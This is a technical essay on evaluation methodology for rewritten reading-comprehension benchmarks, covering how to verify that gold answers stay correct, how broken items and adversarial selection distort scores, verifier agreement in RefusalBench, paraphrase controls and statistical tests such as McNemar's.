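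A summary can draw evenly on its sources and still not report that they disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure more directly whether a text reports disagreement. They split the text into single claims and check each claim against each source separately. The score is the share of claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts, so lower is better. On 100 reports about disputed topics, the score was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts lowered both scores by less than two percentage points.

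Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the small improvement may come partly from the measure. Suppose the two dates for the Oster fire came from separate articles. A checker could split summary B's second sentence into "The fire was in April 1958" and "The fire was in June 1957". One article supports each claim and the other contradicts it, so both claims would count against the summary. A summary that left out the date would score better, but under the ferry key it would fail for not reporting the conflict.

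## How can one check that a rewritten item still has a correct answer?

A rewritten item is broken if its gold answer is wrong, isn't the only correct answer, or has no support in the article. Checking for these faults takes seven steps. The first two are practical to run on every item, and people take part only near the end.

1. Write down whether the rewrite should preserve, change or remove the answer.
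2. Compare the edited text with the original.
3. Have solvers answer from the article without seeing the gold answer.
4. Look for a second answer that a reader could defend.
5. Ask the question without the article.
6. Send the disagreements to people.
7. Publish how many items failed, and at which step.

### Stating the effect and comparing the texts

The record for the distractor "A fire in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service" would be "preserves April 1958". The record for an added sentence that dates the Oster fire to June 1957 would be "removes the answer; accept both dates or a report of the conflict". The test maker should write the record before any model attempts the item, because they may otherwise be tempted to pick whichever label fits the responses.

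In WINSYN, the test built from artificial workplace emails, Sutradhar and colleagues settle the gold answers first, then allow the emails to add only details that don't change those answers. They still needed checks after every stage, because even the best models made subtle mistakes in following instructions. One typical mistake was a project description that mentioned something from the project's future.

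A program can list every word that differs between the old and new versions. If the rewrite adds a distractor, the only difference should be one new sentence. If it negates a statement, someone also has to read the unchanged sentences, since one such as "it returned fourteen months later" can contradict the edit.

Quotations used to support an answer have to match the source exactly. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) had models write questions about documents and quote the passages that support each answer. A program kept a question if its quotations scored at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity to the source. This removes invented quotations, but it would not catch an altered fact. "A fire in April 1968 put it out of service" differs from the original sentence in one character out of 42, so it would pass with a similarity of about 0.98. Human raters judged only about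 85% of the questions that survived the filters to be valid.

### Solving without the key

A solver receives only the article and the question, and may abstain or report a conflict. This is a harder test of the item than showing a verifier the answer key and asking whether it is right. A verifier might approve "the Dunn family" as the owner of the Oster ferry at the time of the fire because it sounds plausible, but a solver has to look for evidence in the article and may find none.

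Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, used this check on rewritten maths problems. One model wrote the new versions, and three models from other families solved them. A version passed only if each solver's most frequent answer matched the original answer. The pass rate was 88% for rewording, 82% for distractors, 77% for changed names and 74% for a change of domain, all below the researchers' 90% target.

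Much of the shortfall seems to have come from the solvers. In one set of problems, 44 versions failed only because a single solver gave no answer or had a tie for its most frequent answer. A failed solve is therefore a reason to check the item. Automatic rejection would discard sound items because the rewrite had made them harder, as intended. The target model should not be one of the solvers either, because the filter would then keep only the items that model gets right.

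### Looking for a second answer

Solvers can agree on an answer, such as April 1958, even when another is just as good, because they all pick the more obvious one. A separate check is to give a model the gold answer and ask it to argue as strongly as it can for a different one. For a multiple-choice item, the model can judge each option separately.

In an audit of medical exam questions reported in *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, and a second review upheld 60 of its objections. The answer key was wrong in 4 cases and outdated in 2. In 15, another answer was equally defensible, and the other 39 questions were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Asking only whether the key was correct could have missed these last two groups, which made up nine tenths of the problems.

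Rewriting a question can leave it with more than one correct answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra options that were written by a language model and meant to be wrong. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that these options lowered accuracy as intended, but that some were implausible and others were correct.

If an item is meant to be ambiguous, the check should find a second answer that is incompatible with the first.

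### Removing the article

If models still answer "April 1958" without the article, the answer key may be correct, but the item doesn't test reading. The question may reveal the answer, or the models may have memorised it.

Balepur and colleagues add a refinement for multiple-choice questions. Three models see only the options, and if most of them pick the right one, they must also guess the question. One item's options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. Picking the can because it is the only drink is a shortcut, but Balepur and colleagues don't count it as a flaw if a model infers that the question is about recycling, because the model has then in effect answered the question. In a reading test this would still be a flaw, because the model didn't need the article.

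### What people have to decide

When a response differs from the key, the cause can be model error, grader error or benchmark error (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). Only a benchmark error means that the item is broken. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a grader error, in which the grading program rejects "4.00" because the key is "4".

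Reviewers should answer the question themselves before judging the key, and should not know which models gave which answer. The medical audit followed both rules, although its reviewers were models. It also had a second reviewer defend the published key, which reduced the objections to the 445 disputed questions from 68 to 60.

Reviewers also need to check some items that caused no disagreement, because reviewing only failures finds only the faults that lower scores. If the rewriter cuts the date of the fire but the old key stays in place, a model that has memorised the date still passes, and a review of failures misses the item. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, experts audited the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models got right, along with 20 that all 21 models got right.

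### Publishing the rejection rate

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Readers need a rejection rate for each type of rewrite, not just an overall one, because filtering changes the mix. In the multi-document part of RefusalBench, the test of unanswerable questions by Muhamed and colleagues, verifiers approved 97% of the false-premise edits but only about 73% of the edits that introduced ambiguity or removed information. The finished benchmark has 1,506 items, of which 527 are false-premise items and only 14 are ambiguous items at medium intensity. An average over all the items mostly reflects the defects that models can easily write.

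All seven steps apply to every type of rewrite, but the likeliest fault differs.

| Rewrite | Check that matters most | Fault it would catch in the ferry item |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Second defensible answer | The new sentence says "the ferry" without naming Selby |
| Contradiction | Solving without the key | Another sentence gives June 1959 for the return, which settles the date |
| Missing information | Comparison, including the unchanged text | A later paragraph still mentions "the 1958 fire" |
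| Vague wording | Second defensible answer | The two answers are compatible, so listing both is a complete reply |
| Negation | Comparison, including the unchanged text | The ferry "returned" although it never stopped |
| Implicit question | Solving without the key | "The event of the late 1950s" fits both the fire and the return |
| Multi-step question | Removing the article, then each fact in turn | One sentence is enough to answer |

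For a summary, the same checks apply to each line of the key.

### What broken items do to a score

Suppose a share *e* of the items is broken and the scoring marks every response to them as wrong. A model with accuracy *a* on the sound items then appears to have an accuracy of

(1 − *e*)*a*.

With *a* = 90% and *e* = 10%, the published score is 81%. The model hasn't changed, but the nine-point drop looks like a weakness in reading.

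Faults in the original test also carry over to the rewritten one, such as the 6.1% of SQuAD answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues disputed. If the rewriter introduces errors into 5% of the remaining items, *e* rises to 1 − 0.939 × 0.95, or 10.8%. The same model would score 84.5% on the original test and 80.3% on the rewritten one, so the rewriter's errors would lower its score by about four points.

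A model sometimes gets credit on a broken item because it happens to match the wrong key. If it does so on a share *c* of them, its score is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *ec*.

For yes-or-no questions, where *c* might be 50%, the 81% becomes 86%. Models can also differ in *c*, which lets broken items distort a ranking. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the faulty data or tuned it to that kind of test.

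### Why failures contain so many broken items

Adaptive methods keep the rewrites that a target model fails, which raises the share of broken ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewrites are broken, and that the model fails all 50 as well as 10% of the 950 sound ones, or 95. The method then keeps 145 rewrites, of which 34% are broken, compared with 5% of the original set.

The problem gets worse as models improve. A model that fails only 2% of the sound items has 19 real failures and the same 50 false ones, so 72% of its failures are broken items. In general, if the model fails a share *f* of the sound items, the broken share of its failures is

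*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Repeated rewriting makes this problem worse. Hou and colleagues' loop allows up to 15 rewrites of each question. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of being broken, and no verifier checked them, a model that answered every sound version correctly would still appear to fail 54% of the questions (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A verifier that caught four in five broken rewrites would reduce the chance of an undetected broken rewrite to 1% per attempt, but the model would still appear to fail 14% of the questions.

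The medical audit found that doubtful answer keys were also concentrated among the hardest questions in an ordinary test. Of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, 65 (61%) had a doubtful key, compared with 13% of the questions that some leading models got right and others got wrong. Removing all the doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the audit's verdicts on which keys are doubtful.

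### How RefusalBench verified its items

For RefusalBench, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each wrote edits, then judged all the edits, including their own, against seven criteria, such as whether the edit followed its instruction and reached the intended intensity. Only items with unanimous approval were kept. The table gives the approval rates for the multi-document items before this filter, in percent.

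| Written by | Claude Sonnet 4 approved | DeepSeek-R1 approved | GPT-4o approved | Nova Pro approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.7 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 78.9 | 90.7 | 99.6 |
| Nova Pro | 38.0 | 65.2 | 83.7 | 99.0 |

On the multi-document benchmark, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of the other models' edits. On the single-document benchmark, the averages were 97.2% and 93.7%. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the first pair of figures to the single-document benchmark in their text, but their matrices show that it belongs to the multi-document one.

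They compare each writer's approval of its own work with the approval it gets from the other three, and take the gap as evidence of self-evaluation bias. By this measure Claude is self-critical, approving 75.7% of its own work against the others' 97.3%, and Nova is very biased in its own favour, approving 99.0% against the others' 62.3%.

The comparison mixes up favouritism and strictness. If one verifier approves 70% of all items and another approves 100%, neither favours its own. But the strict verifier approves 70% of its own items while the lenient one approves all of those same items, so the strict verifier appears biased against its own items by 30 points, and the lenient one appears biased towards its own by the same amount.

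The table fits this explanation well. Nova approved at least 99% of every model's edits, and slightly fewer of its own than of any other model's. Claude was strict with every model's edits. GPT-4o and Nova each approved Claude's and DeepSeek's edits at almost the same rate, and Claude's approval rates were also close, at 75.7% for its own edits and 80.5% for DeepSeek's. A fair test of favouritism would compare a verifier's approval rate for its own edits with its rate for other models' edits that people had judged to be of equal quality.

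The verifiers Claude and GPT-4o also agreed little more often than chance on the single-document items. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, was 0.061. They must still have given the same verdict on roughly 87% of the items, because GPT-4o approved nearly everything and Claude approved about 87%. But GPT-4o rejected so few items that chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement.

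Agreement among all four models was therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a verifier that approves 99% of items adds almost nothing to the check. Claude and DeepSeek did most of the filtering.

An expert in computational linguistics then checked 180 of the approved items from each benchmark, and passed 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several. With a sample of this size, the true rate for items with several documents could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 92%. The expert also saw the original item, the intended defect and the instruction to the rewriter. A contradiction is easier to find when the reader has been told that it exists, so the expert's approval doesn't show that a reader without this information would find the defect. Muhamed and colleagues point out that the pass rates are as high as human agreement on well-known language tests, but measuring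 agreement requires at least two people to judge the same items, and these pass rates come from one person.

### Shared blind spots

Model judges' favouritism towards their own output is a real concern, even though RefusalBench doesn't measure it well. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published experiments on 20 newer models. In 44% of cases the original effect had largely disappeared, but this favouritism had grown stronger. The model that rewrites the items should therefore not be the only one that verifies them.

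Using several models as verifiers helps less than one might hope, because they make the same mistakes. If three verifiers each miss 20% of the broken items, 0.8% get past all three when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same ones. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this overlap for three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated.

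The medical audit may have this weakness too. In 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same alternative to the key. The objection to the key stood in 59 of these, and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer. The key may well have been wrong, or the reviewer may have shared the models' mistake, and only someone with independent knowledge can tell which.

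### What audits of established tests found

Even tests that experts have used for years contain many wrong answers in their answer keys. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), human reviewers checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and estimated an error rate of 6.49%.

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance checked MMLU again using twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 of 5,406 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The 2024 review had already found 34 of the errors, so 29 were new. One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall,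 but the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

A unanimous vote against the key is thus very good evidence that the key is wrong. It is slightly weaker evidence for the models' own answer, which was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct. The absence of a unanimous objection is little evidence that the key is right. The 2024 review had corrected 85 keys in this set, and all twelve models objected to only 34 of them, so relying on unanimous objection would have missed 60% of the known errors.

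Land and Bikel get more out of disagreement by looking at which models disagree. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven tests. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. On an item with a wrong key, the pattern often runs the other way. They describe the chance that a model of ability *θ* matches the key as

*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

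where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, *c* is the rate of matches at very low ability and *d* is the rate at very high ability. They fit the formula twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second version fits better, the strongest models are moving away from the key, and the item gets a flag.

Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 made these judgements from the verdicts of several strong models, so errors the models share could affect them. Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models rejected the key. Of the 200 items this method ranked as most suspicious, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the formula. Many of the errors came from older datasets that later tests had copied, which is a good reason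 to check an item before rewriting it.

Difficult items are especially hard to get right. FrontierMath is a set of research-style mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. On 12 June it released a new version in which it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

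Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a public sample problem had an incorrect statement, an error that a rewriter could easily introduce. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Solvers without access to the answer key would have exposed the mismatch between the statement and the key, because they would have agreed with each other but not with the key.

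## What does a lower score on the rewritten test show?

Suppose a test maker removes the broken items from a rewritten test, and a target model scores five points lower on the 500 sound items that remain than on the originals. The distractors that the rewriter added, such as "A fire in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service", may have misled the model, but other things changed along with them, and any of those could also have lowered the score.

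### Other causes and how to test for them

A model's score can fall on the rewritten test even if the distractor doesn't mislead it. The article is now longer, and part of it comes from a language model, whose style may differ from the rest. Some models also change their answers after any rewording, and a model that answers with some randomness gets a slightly different score each time. Each of these causes has a control, a second comparison that leaves out the distractor or holds something else constant.

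| Possible cause | Control | Ferry example | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Neutral text of the same length | Add "The town library opens late on Thursdays and lends maps to visitors." | The neutral sentence lowers the score as much as the distractor |
| Style of model-written text | Human-written distractors | A person writes the sentence about the Selby ferry | The human version does much less damage |
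| Sensitivity to any rewording | A plain paraphrase | "In what month and year did a fire stop the Oster ferry?" | The paraphrase lowers the score as much |
| Chance | Repeated runs on both versions | Ask the original question five times | Scores on one version vary as much as scores between versions |
| Items that are harder for everyone | Human solvers | People answer both versions | People's scores fall as much |
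| The intended weakness | All of the above, plus a look at the wrong answers | The model answers "May 1949" | The drop survives the controls, and the wrong answers come from the distractor |

The wrong answers are often the most direct evidence of why a score fell. A model that fails because the passage is longer could give any date or none, while one misled by the distractor should keep answering "May 1949". In Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, nearly all the wrong answers came from the added sentence and people's scores hardly fell, which is strong evidence that the added sentence misled the models.

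If people also score lower on the rewritten items, the models' lower scores aren't evidence of a weakness specific to language models. The items can still be valid, since a hard reading question should be hard for people too.

### Comparing the same items before and after

To judge whether chance explains the five-point drop, the test maker should compare the model's two answers to each item. The 500 items might divide like this:

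| | Rewritten item: right | Rewritten item: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original item: right** | 385 | 40 |
| **Original item: wrong** | 15 | 60 |

The model scored 425 out of 500 (85%) on the originals and 400 (80%) on the rewrites. On 445 items the result stayed the same, so only the other 55 carry information about the rewrite. If the rewrite made no difference, each of those 55 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and about 27 or 28 would go from right to wrong. The actual number is 40. McNemar's test turns this imbalance into a statistic:

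(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4.

By chance alone, a value this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests (*p* < 0.001). Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would give a *p* of about 0.04, because that method ignores how closely the two sets match. The 95% range for the drop is about 2 to 8 points.

Keeping only the items that the model originally got right can spoil this test. The score would then fall from 100% to 90.6% (385 of 425), almost twice the drop across all items. The calculation would leave out the 15 improvements and count every random error as an effect of the rewrite. It is also a mistake to treat five questions about one article as independent, because a single confusing sentence can affect all of them.

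The test also can't show what caused the drop. That requires comparing the distractor version directly with a control version. Suppose the neutral sentence about the library lowers the score by two points, with 22 items turning wrong and 12 turning right. The statistic is only 2.9 (*p* about 0.09), but that doesn't show that length has no effect or that the distractor explains all five points. If 32 items that were right with the neutral sentence are wrong with the distractor, and 17 go the other way, the difference between the two versions is only three points, with a statistic of 4.6 and a *p* of about 0.03.

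### How much does rewording alone cost?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran the plain-paraphrase control on a large scale. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write two versions of each item. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. They then evaluated 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original and both rewritten versions of three tests. The table gives the average drop in score.

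| Test | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, a clinical test (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The SQuAD row is the useful one for a reading test. If rewording alone lowers the score by about three points, a three-point drop after adding negation or a distractor isn't evidence of a specific problem with either.

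The MMLU drop is larger, but some of the synonyms damaged the questions. One question is about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the gold answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities" and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", although the prompt required the rewriter to keep the names of theories. A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but the question no longer tests whether the student knows the term. For SQuAD, the prompt required the rewriter to keep the exact words of the gold answer in the passage, which may be one reason the drop there is smaller.

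Damaged terms might also explain why synonyms lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47). A model that knows the correct term can lose more points when the term disappears, and the weakest models, some of which scored no better than guessing, had few points to lose. Kostić and colleagues instead conclude that size doesn't reliably make models more robust.

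In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests, leaving the answer options unchanged. One of the tests is RACE, which uses reading passages from school English exams. Each question had six wordings, the original and five rewordings, and 34 models from 2024 and earlier answered them. On average, the models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, and RACE was among the tests where answers changed most often. Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse and one did better.

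These changes came from the wording, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which removes the randomness. Running the original test five times this way would have produced the same answers each time and made the score look stable when it wasn't. Repeated runs therefore can't replace a paraphrase control.

It is less certain how many of the paraphrases kept their meaning. Lunardi and colleagues point out that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, but two versions can be equally faulty. They also find it reassuring that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, but the number of distinct answers can never fall when versions are added. The rewriting prompt may have caused another problem in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of an unfinished text. The prompt included an instruction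 to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", so some paraphrases may already contain a continuation. Lunardi and colleagues plan manual checks.

### Do the same models stay on top?

A test that lowers every model's score by the same amount can still rank the models correctly. Both studies used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Tau is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 if the ranking doesn't change and 0 if half the pairs swap.

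Lunardi and colleagues found Kendall's tau values above 0.9 on all six tests and concluded that rewording leaves rankings largely unchanged. Kostić and colleagues found values of 0.98 or more on MMLU, but only 0.93 on SQuAD with synonyms and 0.87 with changed sentence structure. They called leaderboards brittle. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order.

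The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average accuracies between 24% and 87%, and a few points of noise rarely reorder models that far apart. On SQuAD, many of the models were almost level. GPT-4.1-Nano dropped from eighth to twelfth place after the synonym rewrite, but it had started at 94.1 on the score that compares answers by meaning, with four other models less than half a point behind. No ranking of those five models is reliable, whichever wording the test uses. A swap between models that were ten points apart would be much stronger evidence that a rewrite tests something new.

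### Are model-written questions harder than human-written ones?

Paraphrase controls compare a model's rewrite with the original. Gill and colleagues instead compared GPT-4 Turbo's questions and edits with those people had written for the same purpose, using two reading tests, CondaQA (negation) and DROP (arithmetic).

Getting valid questions took many rounds. The instructions that human crowdworkers had received worked badly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones. For CondaQA, they prompted GPT-4 Turbo to find what a passage negates and think about what follows from it, but only 37.5% of a first sample of questions were valid. For DROP, 25% were valid with the first new prompt. They then had the model write eight questions for each passage, check each one with further requests, and keep the first that passed. One check rejected questions that only restated the negation, and another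 rejected DROP questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport.

With these filters, validity rose to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The early figures are rough because they come from samples of 16. All 16 trial questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, but validity fell to 88.7% on a larger sample. A list of reasoning types improved the DROP questions, but a similar list for CondaQA made validity much worse.

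#### What the researchers preferred

Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing compared how well generated and human-written questions and edits met the test's guidelines, without being told which were which. They preferred the generated version more often in most categories, but by small margins. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated version in 11 judgements (35.5%) and the human-written one in 10 (32.3%), and the rest were ties.

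The preference looks stronger in a second analysis, which covers only generated items that both an author and the researcher had accepted as valid. For CondaQA questions, the preference is 53.3% to 20.0%. But this analysis favours the model because it removes the bad generated questions and leaves the bad human ones in. Gill and colleagues explain the preference by saying that generated edits are simpler and follow the guidelines more literally, while human writers interpret the rules more freely and add some flair.

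The exception was questions with an added reasoning step. In a human-written example from DROP, the original question asks how much more one Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The harder version asks how much more a painting sold for in 2016 than the 2007 and 2008 sales combined. For this kind of edit, the researchers preferred the human version by 34.4% to 18.8%.

The researchers also disagreed with the author about which of these generated edits were valid. The author accepted 53.1% of them and the researchers 78.1%. The published figures imply that, out of 32 edits, the researchers accepted all 17 that the author accepted and 8 others. The author may have been stricter after spending far longer with the guidelines, but a question with an extra step can also look fine until someone tries to solve it. If the number of edits accepted depends this much on the judge,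 a test maker shouldn't rely on one person's approval.

#### Which version was harder

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only items that an author had judged valid, then paid 59 people to answer the generated questions. They collected 1,242 answers at a cost of $1,744 and kept a question if at least two of three people agreed. The table shows five models' scores on the human-written items, then on the generated ones. CondaQA consistency is again for full bundles of four passages. For DROP, consistency means answering both the question and its harder version correctly.

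| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA consistency | DROP F1 | DROP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 | 28 → 56 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 | 34 → 60 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 | 28 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 | 22 → 44 |

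The generated items were easier for most models. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3, whose CondaQA consistency fell by about 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was another exception in a later version of the study, which covered seven models. GPT-4 Turbo gained no more from its own questions than the other models did, so familiarity with its own writing doesn't explain the result.

The ranking of models also changed on CondaQA. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human-written questions and the highest on the generated ones, while Llama 3.3 went from first to last in consistency. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones, even just for ranking models. On DROP, however, the five models kept the same order by F1.

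The changes in the models' order on CondaQA could easily be due to chance, because the samples are small. There are 59 generated questions and 44 complete sets of four passages, so a single set changes the consistency score by 2.3 points. Llama 3.3's fall in consistency is only about 1.4 times its standard error. On the generated questions, the top four models are less than five points apart, a difference of two or three questions. The human-written and generated items are also different questions, which rules out a more sensitive paired test.

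The DROP gap is too large for that, but the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it, compared with 83.1 on 1,000 other DROP questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo's questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions and much easier than those people had singled out for editing. Unlike GPT-4 Turbo, the human writers also had the advantage of a model to work against, because DROP's rules required questions that an older question-answering program couldn't answer.

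### Why other rewrites cause such large drops

Gill and colleagues' finding and the steep drops in *Breaking Focus* can both be true, because the two studies have different points of comparison. *Breaking Focus* measured its drops from the untouched originals, while Gill and colleagues measured from hard questions that people had written. A rewrite can make an item harder but still leave it easier than a good human writer would have made it.

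The aims also differed. Gill and colleagues' prompts and filters favoured questions that followed the guidelines, and nothing favoured difficult ones. They suspect that splitting the task into small, checked steps made the questions both more valid and easier. In *Breaking Focus*, most of the drop in scores came from searching for sentences that made a model fail, and a single prompt had little effect. Large drops therefore seem to come mostly from repeated selection, and much less from the rewriter's ability to write hard questions.

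GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, and a stronger rewriter might do better. But Gill and colleagues' main warning is that reading a sample and finding it valid reveals little about how hard it is, and this would still apply to a stronger rewriter.

### A correct answer key is not enough

Some researchers doubt that free rewriting is worth fixing. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, argue that ad hoc methods such as paraphrasing and inserting distractors make questions more complex on the surface but less logically valid, and still fail to challenge strong reasoning models. Their alternative, LogiHard, uses fixed rules to turn the options of a multiple-choice question into statements about those options.

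Suppose the options for the date of the Oster fire are 1931, 1958, 1959 and 1964. The new question could ask which of these statements are true:

- The year is 1958 or 1964.
- The year is not 1931.
- The year is 1964.
- The year is neither 1958 nor 1959.

The original answer key gives 1958, so a program can work out that only the top two statements are true. No rewriter has to interpret the article, and the new key is right whenever the original was. Liu and colleagues converted 539 questions from exams such as the LSAT and the Chinese civil service exam. They report that the accuracy of twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, fell by between 31% and 56%. On MMLU questions converted the same way, accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%.

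The objection to free rewriting is partly right, since every type of rewrite produces some broken items, but it is too sweeping. REALHOP's competing chains of facts lowered the scores of 2026 models even though reviewers accepted nearly all the sampled items.

LogiHard also has a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the skill its scores are taken to show. Someone who understands the ferry article perfectly can still misread "neither" or "or". If only a fully correct selection counts, one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, so the chance of error grows with each statement, as it does with each step of a multi-step question. The chance of guessing correctly also drops, from one in four to one in fifteen if at least one statement must be true. Some of the fall in scores would therefore occur even if the model reasoned no worse.

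Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a gap in reasoning, citing as evidence that models tend to miss correct statements and stop too early, while human test-takers don't. That difference is real, but it concerns how thoroughly they check a list rather than how well they reason. The conversion also doesn't force a model to read the article, since a model that memorised "1958" in training can pick the two true statements without it. LogiHard only prevents a model from relying on the memorised position of the correct option.

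The same concern applies to the ferry question with the number puzzle, which has a sound gold answer but tests more than reading.

### Being right every time

A model can also have the skill but use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that measures this on easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original prompt and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

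The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Given several tries, each of the five succeeded at least once in every family. But they succeeded on every try in an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the gap is arithmetic, as with the groups of four in CondaQA. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets sixteen tries in a row right only 61% of the time. The stricter score still matters to someone who wants to use a model without checking its work. It also helps interpret a rewritten test. A model that fails the ferry question with a distractor once, but answers it correctly the next four times, has a different problem from one that answers "May 1949" every time. An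 average over single tries doesn't distinguish these models.

The result is more informative about vision than about reading, because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. Additional reasoning also helped much less on those tasks than on text.

### Are items that one model failed fair to the others?

Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a mild filter that mainly removes prompts that models never get wrong. If each of the five models got a prompt right 95% of the time, the prompt would still have a 64% chance of being kept (1 − 0.95²⁰).

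Other tests filter their questions much more strictly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) gives this as the reason the first scores looked so different from those on other tests. The filtering made low first scores almost certain for the models used to do it.

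Using a single model to select test items can by itself determine how models rank. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each fails 100 of 1,000 sound rewrites, with 40 failures in common. A test maker who keeps only the 100 items that A failed will report 0% for A and 60% for B. If B had been used to select the items, the scores would be reversed. Each test would wrongly show one model reading better than the other, even though all its items are sound and have correct keys.

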